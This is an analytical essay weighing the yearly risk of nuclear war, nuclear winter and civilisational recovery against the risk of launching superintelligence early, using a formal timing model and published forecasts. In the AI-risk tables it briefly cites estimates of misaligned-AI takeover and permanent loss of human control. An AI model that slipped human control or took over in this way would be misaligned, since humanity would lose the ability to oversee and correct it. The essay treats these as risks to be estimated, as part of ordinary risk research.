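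The record is also hard to interpret because only survivors can examine it. Imagine 100 planets, each with a 1 percent yearly risk of its inhabitants going extinct. After 81 years, about 44 planets would still be inhabited, all with an unbroken record of survival. If the yearly risk were 0.05 percent, about 96 would still be inhabited, with exactly the same record. One response is that the record is worthless as evidence, since nobody could observe a different one. Another is that survival is more likely when the risk is low, so surviving is evidence of a low risk. Someone who has survived ten rounds of Russian roulette has good reason to suspect that the gun is empty, even though they could not have considered the question if they had died.

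This matters much less for the wars in the 2024 survey, because a war that killed 10 million people, or even a billion, would leave most of humanity alive to record it. The years since 1945 are therefore fair evidence about wars of that size, though much more doubtful for wars that nobody would survive.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

In the 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and superforecasters on whether deterrence is fragile or robust, or on whether a nuclear strike would lead to escalation. The two groups differed more over how often dangerous conflicts would occur. The median expert put the chance of fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people by 2030 at 5 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1.8 percent. The figures for India and Pakistan were 20 and 6.5 percent.

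That explains only part of the gap. Both groups thought fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe. Tripling the medians gives about 15 percent for experts and 3 percent for superforecasters, so the experts' estimate would still be five times higher with a war already under way. Experts apparently also consider a war between nuclear powers more likely to cause 10 million deaths than superforecasters do.

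Some of the difference may come from who takes part. People who fear nuclear war have more reason to make a career of studying it. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42 percent of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The movement gives global catastrophes a lot of attention. The announcement itself reports that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons, which seems to reflect temperament more than knowledge of nuclear weapons.

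Superforecasters may have a bias in the other direction. Tournaments with questions that last a few months tend to reward people who bet that little will change, a habit that works in most years but misses rare, large changes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for persuasion.

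The public's median deserves less weight than either. Williams and colleagues recruited these respondents from earlier studies that had advertised on Facebook to people interested in world news. In the 2022 public survey, asking for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage lowered the estimates about a millionfold.

### What a good track record is worth here

Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that were settled within one to six months. Long-range tests are rare, but in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored some forecasts from 1997. They had asked 34 people to estimate the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The 11 experts on the spread of nuclear weapons averaged 5 percent for the next ten years and 11 percent for the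 next 25. The others, educated generalists, averaged 13 and 18 percent. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the experts scored better. The experts were also better at predicting which countries would openly acquire the bomb.

Tetlock and colleagues then asked how the scores would have changed if there had been a war. They used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so lower scores are better. The experts' average was 0.01 and the generalists' was 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the averages would have been 0.85 and 0.73, and the generalists would have scored better. The 1997 answers were also crude, because the scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points and someone who thought the risk was 3 percent had to choose between zero and 10.

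Other alarming forecasts have passed without a nuclear attack. Williams and colleagues recall that in 2005 the Lugar Survey asked 79 security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and their median answer was 20 percent. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) includes a table of forecasts from autumn 2022, in which the forecasting firm Good Judgment gave Russia a 5 percent chance of detonating a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. A group of successful forecasters called Samotsvety had said 16 percent a few weeks earlier. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of imminent global nuclear war at 17 percent. An event with a 20 percent chance should fail to happen four times in five, so these cases are only mild evidence that worried people overestimate the risk.

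We may not know even in 2045 whether the experts or the superforecasters were right. The median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then at 5 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. If none has happened, the evidence will favour the superforecaster by only about 1.04 to 1 (99 percent against 95). If one has happened, it will favour the expert by 5 to 1.

### A working range

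A reasonable range for the yearly risk of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people is 0.05 to 0.5 percent, with about 0.2 percent as a middle value. The low end is the superforecasters' median. The high end is about twice the experts' median and well within the middle half of their forecasts. The record since 1945 is compatible with the whole range. The range is a judgement, not a statistical confidence interval, and a quarter of the experts gave forecasts that imply a yearly risk of nearly 1 percent or more. Over 30 years, the range implies a total risk of 1.5 to 14 percent, or about 6 percent at the middle value.

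This is a high-risk regime by the standards of public safety. A yearly chance of one in 500 of a war that kills at least 10 million people means an average of at least 20,000 deaths a year, and the average would be far higher if such wars usually killed hundreds of millions. But Macias needs "high-risk regime" to mean a civilisation so close to ruin that it should gamble recklessly, and the phrase fits much less well in that sense. Even at the top of the range, humanity would probably get through the next 30 years without a war of this size, and it is even more likely to avoid permanent ruin from nuclear war.

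## Could civilisation recover from a nuclear war?

A nuclear war could become an existential catastrophe only through its after-effects. Soot from burning cities might cause a nuclear winter, the after-effect most likely to reach every country. Scientists have disagreed about its severity since the early 1980s. They know even less about how survivors would behave, which matters just as much for recovery.

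### From burning cities to a colder world

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can start fires kilometres away. Its blast wave then knocks down buildings, which puts out some fires and starts others. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single large fire with a strong column of hot air rising above it. Hiroshima burned in a firestorm but Nagasaki did not, even though the Nagasaki bomb was more powerful.

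How long smoke stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. Rain clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, which starts roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, because rain does not form there. Sunlight also warms the black particles, which lifts them higher. This lifting has been seen in wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, which sent smoke into the stratosphere, where it circled the world for months. But those fires produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the smallest war in most nuclear-winter studies produces 5 million tonnes, 250 times as much.

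Soot at that height blocks sunlight, which cools the surface and reduces rainfall. In the simulations behind much of the famine research, 5 million tonnes of soot cools the world's cropland by up to 1.5°C, and 150 million tonnes cools it by up to about 15°C. The cooling peaks within a year or two and lasts for about a decade.

*Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) describes a newer simulation, from the University of Exeter, that shows a similar pattern. In the first year after a simulated nuclear war at the border between Ukraine and Russia, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average, with drops of up to 5°C in parts of Russia and 4°C in parts of the United States. The disruption lasted about six years. The researchers assumed 5 million tonnes of soot, rather than calculating how much such a war would produce, so that they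 could compare their results with earlier studies that had used the same figure.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

That amount is the most uncertain physical factor. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by the US Congress, concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand much less about how wars would unfold, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Nobody has good data on how much there is to burn in modern cities, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much of the smoke would be black carbon, which absorbs sunlight. Historical city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed. The review committee ran no simulations of its own and left out radioactive fallout, so it did not estimate how many people would die.

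These uncertainties multiply. If the amount of material burned, the share of it that turns into soot and the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere could each be half or double the best guess, the amount of soot reaching the stratosphere could be anywhere from an eighth of the best guess to eight times it. That range is enough to turn a mild cooling into a catastrophic one.

The published estimates differ even more than that. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, notes that they range from nuclear winter being impossible to it being guaranteed. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found much milder effects, but others cannot easily check the result because the data and code are hard to get. The Los Alamos researchers have criticised the climate scientist Alan Robock's group, which has done much of the research, for pessimistic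 assumptions. Many later studies reuse that group's simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) projects thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths after even a regional war, but it draws on existing simulations of the same two soot amounts, 5 and 150 million tonnes.

The size of the war also matters. The National Academies committee proposed four scenarios for future research, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and assumed that each country would hold back half of its stockpile. In the usual 150-million-tonne scenario, 4,400 warheads explode over urban targets. That is more than the 4,012 that all nine nuclear states together now deploy, so the scenario is closer to a worst case than to a typical large war.

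Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Brian Toon, a leading nuclear-winter researcher, complained in the abstract for a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that no US federal agency had set up the research programme the Academies recommended. A scientific panel will report to the United Nations General Assembly in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reports that one member, Tomonaga, has already said he hopes to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Even the bleakest of the standard famine models projects far fewer deaths than that.

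### From cooling to famine

Lili Xia and colleagues produced the best-known of those models in 2022. They fed the simulated changes in temperature, rain and sunlight into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and used a second model for sea fishing. They then worked out how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war, once people had eaten stored food. In the version below, countries stop trading food, and people eat half the grain that would otherwise feed livestock. The last column is the number of people who would starve if everyone else got just enough to live on.

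| Soot, million tonnes | Warheads on urban targets | Yield of each, kilotons | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

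Xia and colleagues modelled six nuclear wars, five of them between India and Pakistan. In the sixth and largest, warheads hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan and three European countries. The study used population figures from 2010, when the countries it covered had 6.7 billion people. In the largest war, about 80 percent of those people would starve, and about 1.4 billion would still have enough to eat. Australia would do unusually well because its wheat would suffer little from the cooling.

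Much of the predicted famine depends on assumptions about how people would respond. In the 47-million-tonne war, 2.5 billion people would have no food. But if people ate all the crops that livestock now eat, wasted nothing at home and shared the food equally around the world, the same harvests would feed everyone. After the largest war, even these measures would not be enough, because crop production would fall by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years.

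Xia and colleagues left out measures that would reduce deaths, such as switching to hardier crops, building greenhouses and making food without sunlight. They also left out fuel and fertiliser shortages, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage, which would increase deaths. It is hard to say which set of omissions matters more.

A newer crop study by Yuning Shi and colleagues reached similar results. They simulated maize at 38,572 locations under six war scenarios, according to ScienceAlert's *A nuclear winter could destroy much of the world's food supply*. PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable* reports that the annual harvest would fall by 7 percent after a regional war and 80 percent after a global one. But no crop model has yet been calibrated for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and Jehn says growth-chamber experiments to fill this gap are still under way.

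Jehn argues that nothing in physics or current technology would stop humanity from producing enough food, for instance by moving crops to warmer regions, farming seaweed and growing protein in bioreactors. He had help from ALLFED, a group that researches such foods and so has a stake in their promise. He expects the main obstacle to be poor cooperation. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, exporting countries restricted sales to protect their own supplies, even though the shortage was tiny compared with what a nuclear winter would cause. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, Nick Ritchie's paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds that food, water, power and finance depend on one another, so even a limited nuclear exchange could overwhelm governments when people most needed them.

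### How far extinction estimates lie below those for war

Billions of deaths would be the worst disaster in history, but most people who have studied the question do not expect extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. A 0.2 percent yearly risk of a war that kills at least 10 million people accumulates to about 18 percent over a century, 180 times Ord's figure.

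The 2022 forecasting tournament allows a more direct comparison because the same people forecast both events. The Forecasting Research Institute counted an outcome as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

| Median forecast by 2100 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
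| Second figure divided by the first | about 2% | about 7% |

Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals believed, and there were just 13 nuclear experts. Still, both groups apparently thought humanity would have at least a 90% chance of surviving a war that killed more than 800 million people. The experts thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction seven times as likely. The Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some forecasters distrusted the nuclear-winter research because many of the researchers had campaigned for arms control. Others pointed out that people live in places no one would target, such as remote Pacific islands.

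Some estimates are far lower. One analyst multiplied a 1.3 percent yearly chance of nuclear use by a 4 percent chance that food production would then be insufficient, and by a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage would end in extinction. The result is an extinction risk of about 1 in 2 billion a year. But the one-in-a-million figure came from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which is weak evidence about a species that is starving. The estimate also doesn't allow enough for the chance that the model is wrong. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, the overall estimate should be at least 1 in a million.

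Some physical effects are also poorly studied. Most nuclear-winter simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, although the oceans would recover more slowly than the land. The National Academies committee also thought that snow and ice could prolong the cold by reflecting more sunlight. These gaps are a reason for caution about very low estimates of extinction risk, but they are not positive evidence that extinction would occur.

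### The argument over the last 20 percent

Macias also posted his essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, where a critic objected to the word "existential". The critic thought it barely possible that a nuclear war could kill 80 percent of humanity, and asked what would kill the other 20 percent if it did. Some could survive as hunters, gatherers or small farmers, and the critic saw no reason why they could not rebuild an industrial society, however painfully.

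Macias replied that a war would destroy the power supply and most electronics, that nuclear winter would kill billions, and that a second round of wars would inevitably follow. The critic doubted that most electronics would fail and asked why society had not collapsed in Europe during the world wars, or in China during simultaneous civil war and Japanese invasion. He complained that Macias kept adding unsupported claims. Macias answered that the collapse, like the usefulness of parachutes, was too obvious to need evidence.

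The critic was right about extinction, and Macias conceded the point here too. But the world wars are a weak comparison, because some regions, above all the United States, kept their farms and factories and could help the others rebuild. After a nuclear winter there might be few undamaged countries with food to spare.

Macias then fell back on the claim that no open society would survive. He asked what the point of waiting would be if humanity recovered after 2,000 years and faced the same decision about AGI again. But a second chance is worth a great deal, at least to those who care about the long future.

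### Testing the trap of repeated wars

In his replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, Macias gave an example of the repeated nuclear wars he feared. If recovery takes 1,000 years and a major nuclear war comes every 150 years, humanity never has time to recover. He offered this as a simplification and did not expect it to happen literally. For the trap to be permanent, major wars would have to keep recurring before civilisation could recover from the last one.

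Suppose major wars happen at random, once every 150 years on average, and each one sets recovery back to the start. The chance that a peace lasts at least *R* years is then e^(−*R*/150), and the average wait until one has lasted that long is 150 × (e^(*R*/150) − 1) years.

| Years of peace needed to recover | Chance that a given peace lasts that long | Average wait until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 140 years |
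| 300 | 14% | 960 years |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 118,000 years |

With Macias's numbers, the trap is terrible but not quite permanent, because the average wait is shorter than the million years or so that a mammal species typically lasts. The wait depends heavily on both of his assumptions. If recovery takes 300 years instead of 1,000, the average wait falls to less than 1,000 years. If recovery takes 1,000 years but major wars come only every 500 years on average (a 0.2 percent chance each year), the average wait is about 3,200 years.

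The two assumptions also conflict. Nuclear weapons need reactors or enrichment plants, precision engineering and regular maintenance. A society still 900 years from recovery would struggle to keep its old warheads working, let alone build new ones. Major wars would therefore probably stop until industry returned, and by then much of the recovery would already have happened. Later wars might also do less damage, because there would be fewer warheads and smaller cities.

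This problem doesn't arise in the future Macias expects, in which totalitarian states keep their industry and fight frequent nuclear wars. But such states would still have factories, engineers and some science, so their losses would be mainly political. For those losses to be permanent, every reform and revolution would have to fail, no region could stay out of the wars for long, and no state could win and then become less brutal. A state that won outright might stop the wars but remain totalitarian, which could also be an existential catastrophe if its rule never ended.

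Past recoveries give some reason to doubt all this. Hiroshima regained its pre-war population in little more than a decade, with help from the rest of Japan. Europe took roughly two centuries to regain its numbers after the Black Death, but its states, universities and crafts survived. After the palace societies of Bronze Age Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries and then adopted a new alphabet, which shows that people can recover lost skills even after many generations. These cases make a recovery time of 1,000 years look pessimistic, though not absurd.

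However, none of them was a global disaster, and none involved nuclear weapons. Survivors of a nuclear war would have books, domesticated crops and plenty of scrap metal, which the first industrial societies had to do without or build up slowly. But earlier generations have already used the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. Material recovery still seems much more likely than not. The kind of government that would come with it is less certain.

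### Permanent harm after a recovery

A nuclear war could still ruin humanity's prospects if it led to another catastrophe or changed who controlled the future. Some people who consider direct extinction very unlikely think most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons comes from these indirect effects.

Cooperation would probably suffer first, because governments that had just fought a nuclear war, or had closed their borders to keep food in, would find it hard to agree on controlling other dangerous technologies. People's values might also change. In his exchange with Macias, Wagner accepted that nuclear wars would probably leave the world more hateful and warlike, with slower growth. Liberal democracy is recent and may owe much to luck, so people rebuilding from a disaster might not choose it again.

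An all-out nuclear war could also lead governments to use biological weapons. A state with a secret arsenal would have less reason to hold back once its cities were burning, and the war would already have wrecked the hospitals and laboratories that might otherwise have stopped an epidemic from spreading. A pandemic could reach the remote places that nuclear weapons would miss. It is unknown how large such arsenals are, or whether any could threaten humanity as a whole.

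The war might also decide who builds advanced AI. If it destroyed the economies of NATO and Russia, a surviving power could dominate the world and develop AGI without rivals or outside scrutiny. Macias expects that one of the militarised states he describes would eventually build AGI for war. Tyrannies have ended partly because rulers died and soldiers changed sides. A government with obedient AI would need fewer people to stay loyal, so a dictatorship that might otherwise have lasted 50 years could become permanent.

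This is the best reason to think that a survivable war could be an existential catastrophe, but the evidence for it is thin. The world responded to the Second World War by founding the United Nations and building a lasting peace in Western Europe, but the First World War was followed by fascism and another war. A nuclear war could push politics in either direction. The argument also treats powerful AI in the wrong hands as a way for humanity to lose its future. Anyone who uses it to justify hurrying therefore has to consider that a race could put AI in the wrong hands without any nuclear war.

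### From the risk of war to the risk of permanent ruin

The yearly existential risk from nuclear war is roughly *h* × *q*, where *h* is the yearly chance of a large war and *q* is the chance that civilisation would never recover from it. The table below takes *h* from the earlier range for wars that kill at least 10 million people. There is no comparable evidence for *q*, so the table uses three values.

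Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century is about 0.001 percent a year, which implies a value of 0.5 percent if *h* is 0.2 percent. A value of 2 percent matches the superforecasters' ratio in the tournament. That ratio was for much larger wars, which makes it high for this purpose, but it covered only extinction and left out permanent tyranny. A value of 10 percent is for someone who gives a lot of weight to the indirect route.

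| Chance that the war is irreversible | Yearly risk if *h* is 0.05% | Yearly risk if *h* is 0.2% | Yearly risk if *h* is 0.5% | Over 30 years if *h* is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.00025% | 0.001% | 0.0025% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.6% |

The yearly figures differ by a factor of 200. The middle one, 0.004 percent or 1 in 25,000, is a reasonable working value, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Macias's view implies a much higher *q*, because he expects almost any major nuclear war to end free societies for good. If half of all wars that killed 10 million people did that, the existential risk would be 0.1 percent a year, or about 3 percent over 30 years. Even a very severe nuclear winter would not justify that figure, because it also depends on later governments never improving.

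## How high must nuclear risk be before waiting for safer AI stops paying?

Whether an existential risk from nuclear war of about 0.004 percent a year is a reason to build superintelligence sooner depends on how much safer AI becomes with each year of waiting. If waiting made AI no safer, even a tiny nuclear risk would be a reason to hurry, but if each year of research made AI much safer, only a very large nuclear risk would be.

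### The timing rule

Let *d* be the background risk, meaning the existential risk that would remain each year if nobody built advanced AI. For now, *d* covers only nuclear war. Let *p*(*t*) be the transition risk if someone launches a superintelligence *t* years after that first becomes possible. Assume also that a successful launch ends the background risk for good. Humanity then survives if it avoids a catastrophe for *t* years and the launch goes well:

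chance of survival = e^(−*dt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

Waiting another year lowers *p* but also exposes humanity to another year of background risk. That exposure reduces the chance of success by *d*(1 − *p*) rather than *d*, because a nuclear catastrophe makes no difference if the launch would have failed anyway. So waiting is worthwhile as long as *p* falls by more than *d*(1 − *p*) a year. Binder published this model in 2021, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites it as a minimal version of the problem.

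Getting a launch date from the rule requires an assumption about how quickly AI becomes safer. Suppose *p* falls at a constant proportional rate *r*. If *r* is 10 percent a year, a risk of 10 percent falls to about 9 percent in the first year and by smaller amounts after that. The time to launch is when *p* reaches *d*/(*r* + *d*), because the yearly fall in risk, *r* × *p*, then equals the loss from waiting.

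The table applies this to a transition risk that starts at 10 percent and falls at 10 percent a year. Launching immediately would give a 90 percent chance of survival.

| Yearly background risk | What it stands for | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Ord's figure for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 per century | 0.01% | 69 years | 99.9% |
| 0.004% | A large war has a 0.2% yearly chance, and one in 50 is irreversible | 0.04% | 55 years | 99.7% |
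| 0.024% | The median expert's 0.24% for a large war, and one in ten is irreversible | 0.24% | 37 years | 98.9% |
| 0.24% | The same 0.24%, and every large war is irreversible | 2.3% | 15 years | 94.3% |
| 0.67% | One ruinous war every 150 years, as in Macias's example | 6.3% | 5 years | 90.8% |

The exact length of the wait matters less than it seems, because most of the benefit comes early. With a background risk of 0.004 percent, Wagner's proposed ten-year delay would raise the chance of survival from 90 to about 96 percent, roughly two-thirds of the largest gain possible from waiting. With Macias's 0.67 percent, the same delay would leave the chance almost unchanged. Even the best delay would then add less than one percentage point, so timing would be nearly irrelevant and there would be no urgent need to hurry.

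An error in *d* also changes the wait less than one might expect, because at this rate of safety progress each doubling of the background risk brings the launch forward by about seven years. Someone unsure of *d* can use an average as a rough guide, though a small chance of a very high figure will account for most of it. For example, someone who gives Macias's 0.67 percent a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise believes 0.004 percent, has an average of about 0.07 percent, which implies a wait of about 27 years.

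In the model, giving up superintelligence for good is never the best choice, however dangerous superintelligence is. A constant background risk eventually destroys a civilisation that waits forever, so any launch with some chance of success is better than none. The length of a worthwhile wait also has a limit that doesn't depend on *r*. If the starting AI risk is 10 percent, even a delay that made AI perfectly safe could not make up for more than about 10.5 percent of accumulated background risk. Humanity would reach that limit after 16 years at 0.67 percent a year, 44 years at 0.24 percent and about 2,600 years at 0.004 percent.

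### Why slow safety progress can favour speed

Now suppose that AI risk again starts at 10 percent but falls at only 1 percent a year. For the three smaller background risks in the table, the waits lengthen to about 461, 322 and 145 years. For the two larger ones, the rule's thresholds for launching are AI risks of 19 and 40 percent. AI risk starts below both, so it is best to launch at once.

With a background risk of 0.24 percent, nuclear war lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points during the first year of waiting. If safety improves at 10 percent a year, safer AI raises that chance by about one point, so the wait is worthwhile. At 1 percent a year, the gain is only 0.1 points, which is less than the loss from nuclear risk.

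Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the safety work is finished sooner. With the same background risk, the best wait is zero if safety improves by less than about 2.2 percent a year, about 16 years if it improves by 5 percent, and 6 years if it improves by 50 percent. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a related model, where delays are longest when progress is fairly slow but not negligible.

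This result is uncomfortable for people who want to slow AI because alignment research is going badly, since delay makes things worse if the research is going badly enough and the background risk is high enough. But launching at once means accepting a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe because every alternative in the model is worse. The model also holds *r* fixed, while governments and companies could raise it by putting more people and computing power into safety research. With a background risk of 0.24 percent, raising *r* from 1 to 10 percent would lift the best chance of survival from 90 to 94 percent. The long waits at lower background risks can't serve as plans either, because nobody can say how fast AI safety will improve over three centuries.

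### How large is the risk from AI?

The starting risk of 10 percent was only an illustration. Published estimates run from less than 1 percent to 75 percent, partly because they measure different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that no scientific way exists to determine the odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include lesser disasters.

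Several of the estimates below come from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast companies should develop AI. The highest estimate is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The 2026 expert figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute carried out in May and June.

| Who | What they estimated | Chance |
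|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| AI researchers, surveys | Catastrophe from AI | 5–10% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century | 10% |
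| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by a misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Permanent loss of control during an 18-month race to AI that outperforms top experts | 75% |

The rule uses the chance that a superintelligence launched on the first possible day would cause an existential catastrophe, and none of these estimates measures quite that. Ord's 10 percent allows for the safety work he expected people to do first, so his figure for an immediate launch would presumably be higher. The 2026 experts estimated the chance of mass death, which humanity might recover from. Their median was five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress, and many said this was because faster progress leaves less time to adapt. That is consistent with *p* falling over time, but rapid progress also means more powerful AI, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of delay.

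Since the starting risk, *p*, is so uncertain, it helps to ask how high the background risk, *d*, must be before any wait stops being worthwhile. Launching at once is best when *d* is at least *r* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Starting risk from AI | Break-even background risk if *r* is 10% a year | Break-even background risk if *r* is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| 5% | 0.53% | 0.053% |
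| 10% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.0% |

A nuclear risk of 0.004 percent a year is below every figure in this table. If AI risk starts at 10 percent and falls at 10 percent a year, the break-even point is a nuclear risk of 1.1 percent a year. To reach that, a war that kills 10 million people would have to be more than four times as likely each year as the median expert estimates, and every such war would have to be irreversible. The nuclear argument for launching sooner is stronger when safety progress is slow. A background risk of 0.1 percent a year assumes that half of all large wars end in permanent ruin. That risk is enough to justify an immediate launch if AI risk starts at 5 percent and falls at 1 percent a year, and almost enough if AI risk starts at 10 percent.

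Waiting can still be the better choice for someone who doubts that AI is very dangerous, because low estimates for AI in the 2022 tournament tended to go with low ones for nuclear war. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons is equivalent to about 0.001 percent a year. If their 0.38 percent for AI is the starting risk, the best wait under the rule is about 37 years when *r* is 10 percent and about 139 years when it is 1 percent. Launching at once makes sense only for someone who combines a low estimate for AI with a high one for nuclear war, or who thinks safety research achieves almost nothing.

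### McAleese's comparison

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) made a similar comparison with simpler arithmetic. He assumed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would cut this by about one percentage point. He compared that gain with Ord's estimates of the risks that build up over time. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroid strikes together add about 0.003 percent a year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and about 1,000 times as much as nuclear war alone adds.

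The 50 percent and the one point a year are both guesses, as McAleese acknowledges. He chose 50 percent because it lies between Ord's 10 percent, which assumes a lot of safety work, and the 90 percent or more that he thought possible with none. One point a year implies that alignment would take about 50 years to solve. He argued that estimates accurate to within a factor of ten were good enough, because the risks he was comparing differ by far more than that. This is fair for the nuclear comparison, since even a 0.01-point cut in AI risk from a year of research would be ten times Ord's yearly nuclear risk.

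The shape of the decline in AI risk is also a guess, and it affects how long to wait more than whether to wait. If the risk falls by one percentage point every year, it reaches zero after 50 years and there is no reason to wait longer. If it instead falls each year by 2 percent of what remains, the first-year drop is still one point, but the best wait is about 290 years.

McAleese's main caveat is that if a superintelligence could guard against the dangers of other future technologies, building it first might mean facing one dangerous transition instead of several. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers from human activity and 1 in 50 for other dangers from human activity. Together these come to about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI and about 80 times his nuclear figure.

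The 8 percent, spread evenly over the century, is a background risk of about 0.09 percent a year. In the example where AI risk starts at 10 percent and falls at 10 percent a year, this shortens the best wait from 55 years, the figure for nuclear war alone, to about 24. So biotechnology, rather than nuclear weapons, may be the best reason to limit a delay. But spreading the risk evenly is crude, because these dangers depend on inventions that people might also postpone. McAleese therefore favoured differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If that worked, people could delay AI without the other dangers arriving first.

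### Counting ordinary deaths

The rule so far counts only existential catastrophes. Bostrom's 2026 paper applies the same trade-off to the life expectancy of people alive today, and favours launching much sooner. His background risk is ordinary death, at 2.5 percent a year. He expects a successful superintelligence to cut this to about 0.07 percent by curing disease and ageing. If AI risk started at 10 percent and fell by 10 percent a year, his formula would justify launching at once. With a starting risk of 50 percent and the same rate of decline, the best wait would be 9.4 years.

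Nuclear war barely affects this result. Even if a large war had a 0.2 percent yearly chance and always killed half of humanity, it would add only 0.1 percentage points to the yearly death rate. The case for speed rests on deaths from old age and disease, and on Bostrom's choice to leave future generations out of this analysis. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may find it persuasive.

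### Would success end nuclear risk?

The rule assumes that a successful superintelligence removes the whole background risk. If it removed only half, because it could advise governments but not disarm them, only that half would be a reason to hurry, and *d* in the formula should be halved. A lag between launch and disarmament matters less, because if disarming the world took ten years after any launch, humanity would face ten years of background risk after launch whichever date it chose, and the best date would stay the same.

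Alignment might also succeed too late to help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that some problems will arise before AI is capable enough to manage them. For example, a small group could use a moderately capable AI to take permanent control of a country, and a later superintelligence could not restore the balance if that group controlled it. Such outcomes belong in *p* in the timing rule, even though the AI would be doing what its owners wanted.

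### Does the background risk stay the same while humanity waits?

It is doubtful that *d* is constant and independent of AI, though the assumption is convenient. If arms control revived, the background risk would fall and waiting would be less dangerous. If nearly superintelligent AI destabilized nuclear deterrence, the risk would rise just when a pause seemed most useful. Bostrom thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely than one for the better at that stage, partly because the higher stakes could trigger a major war.

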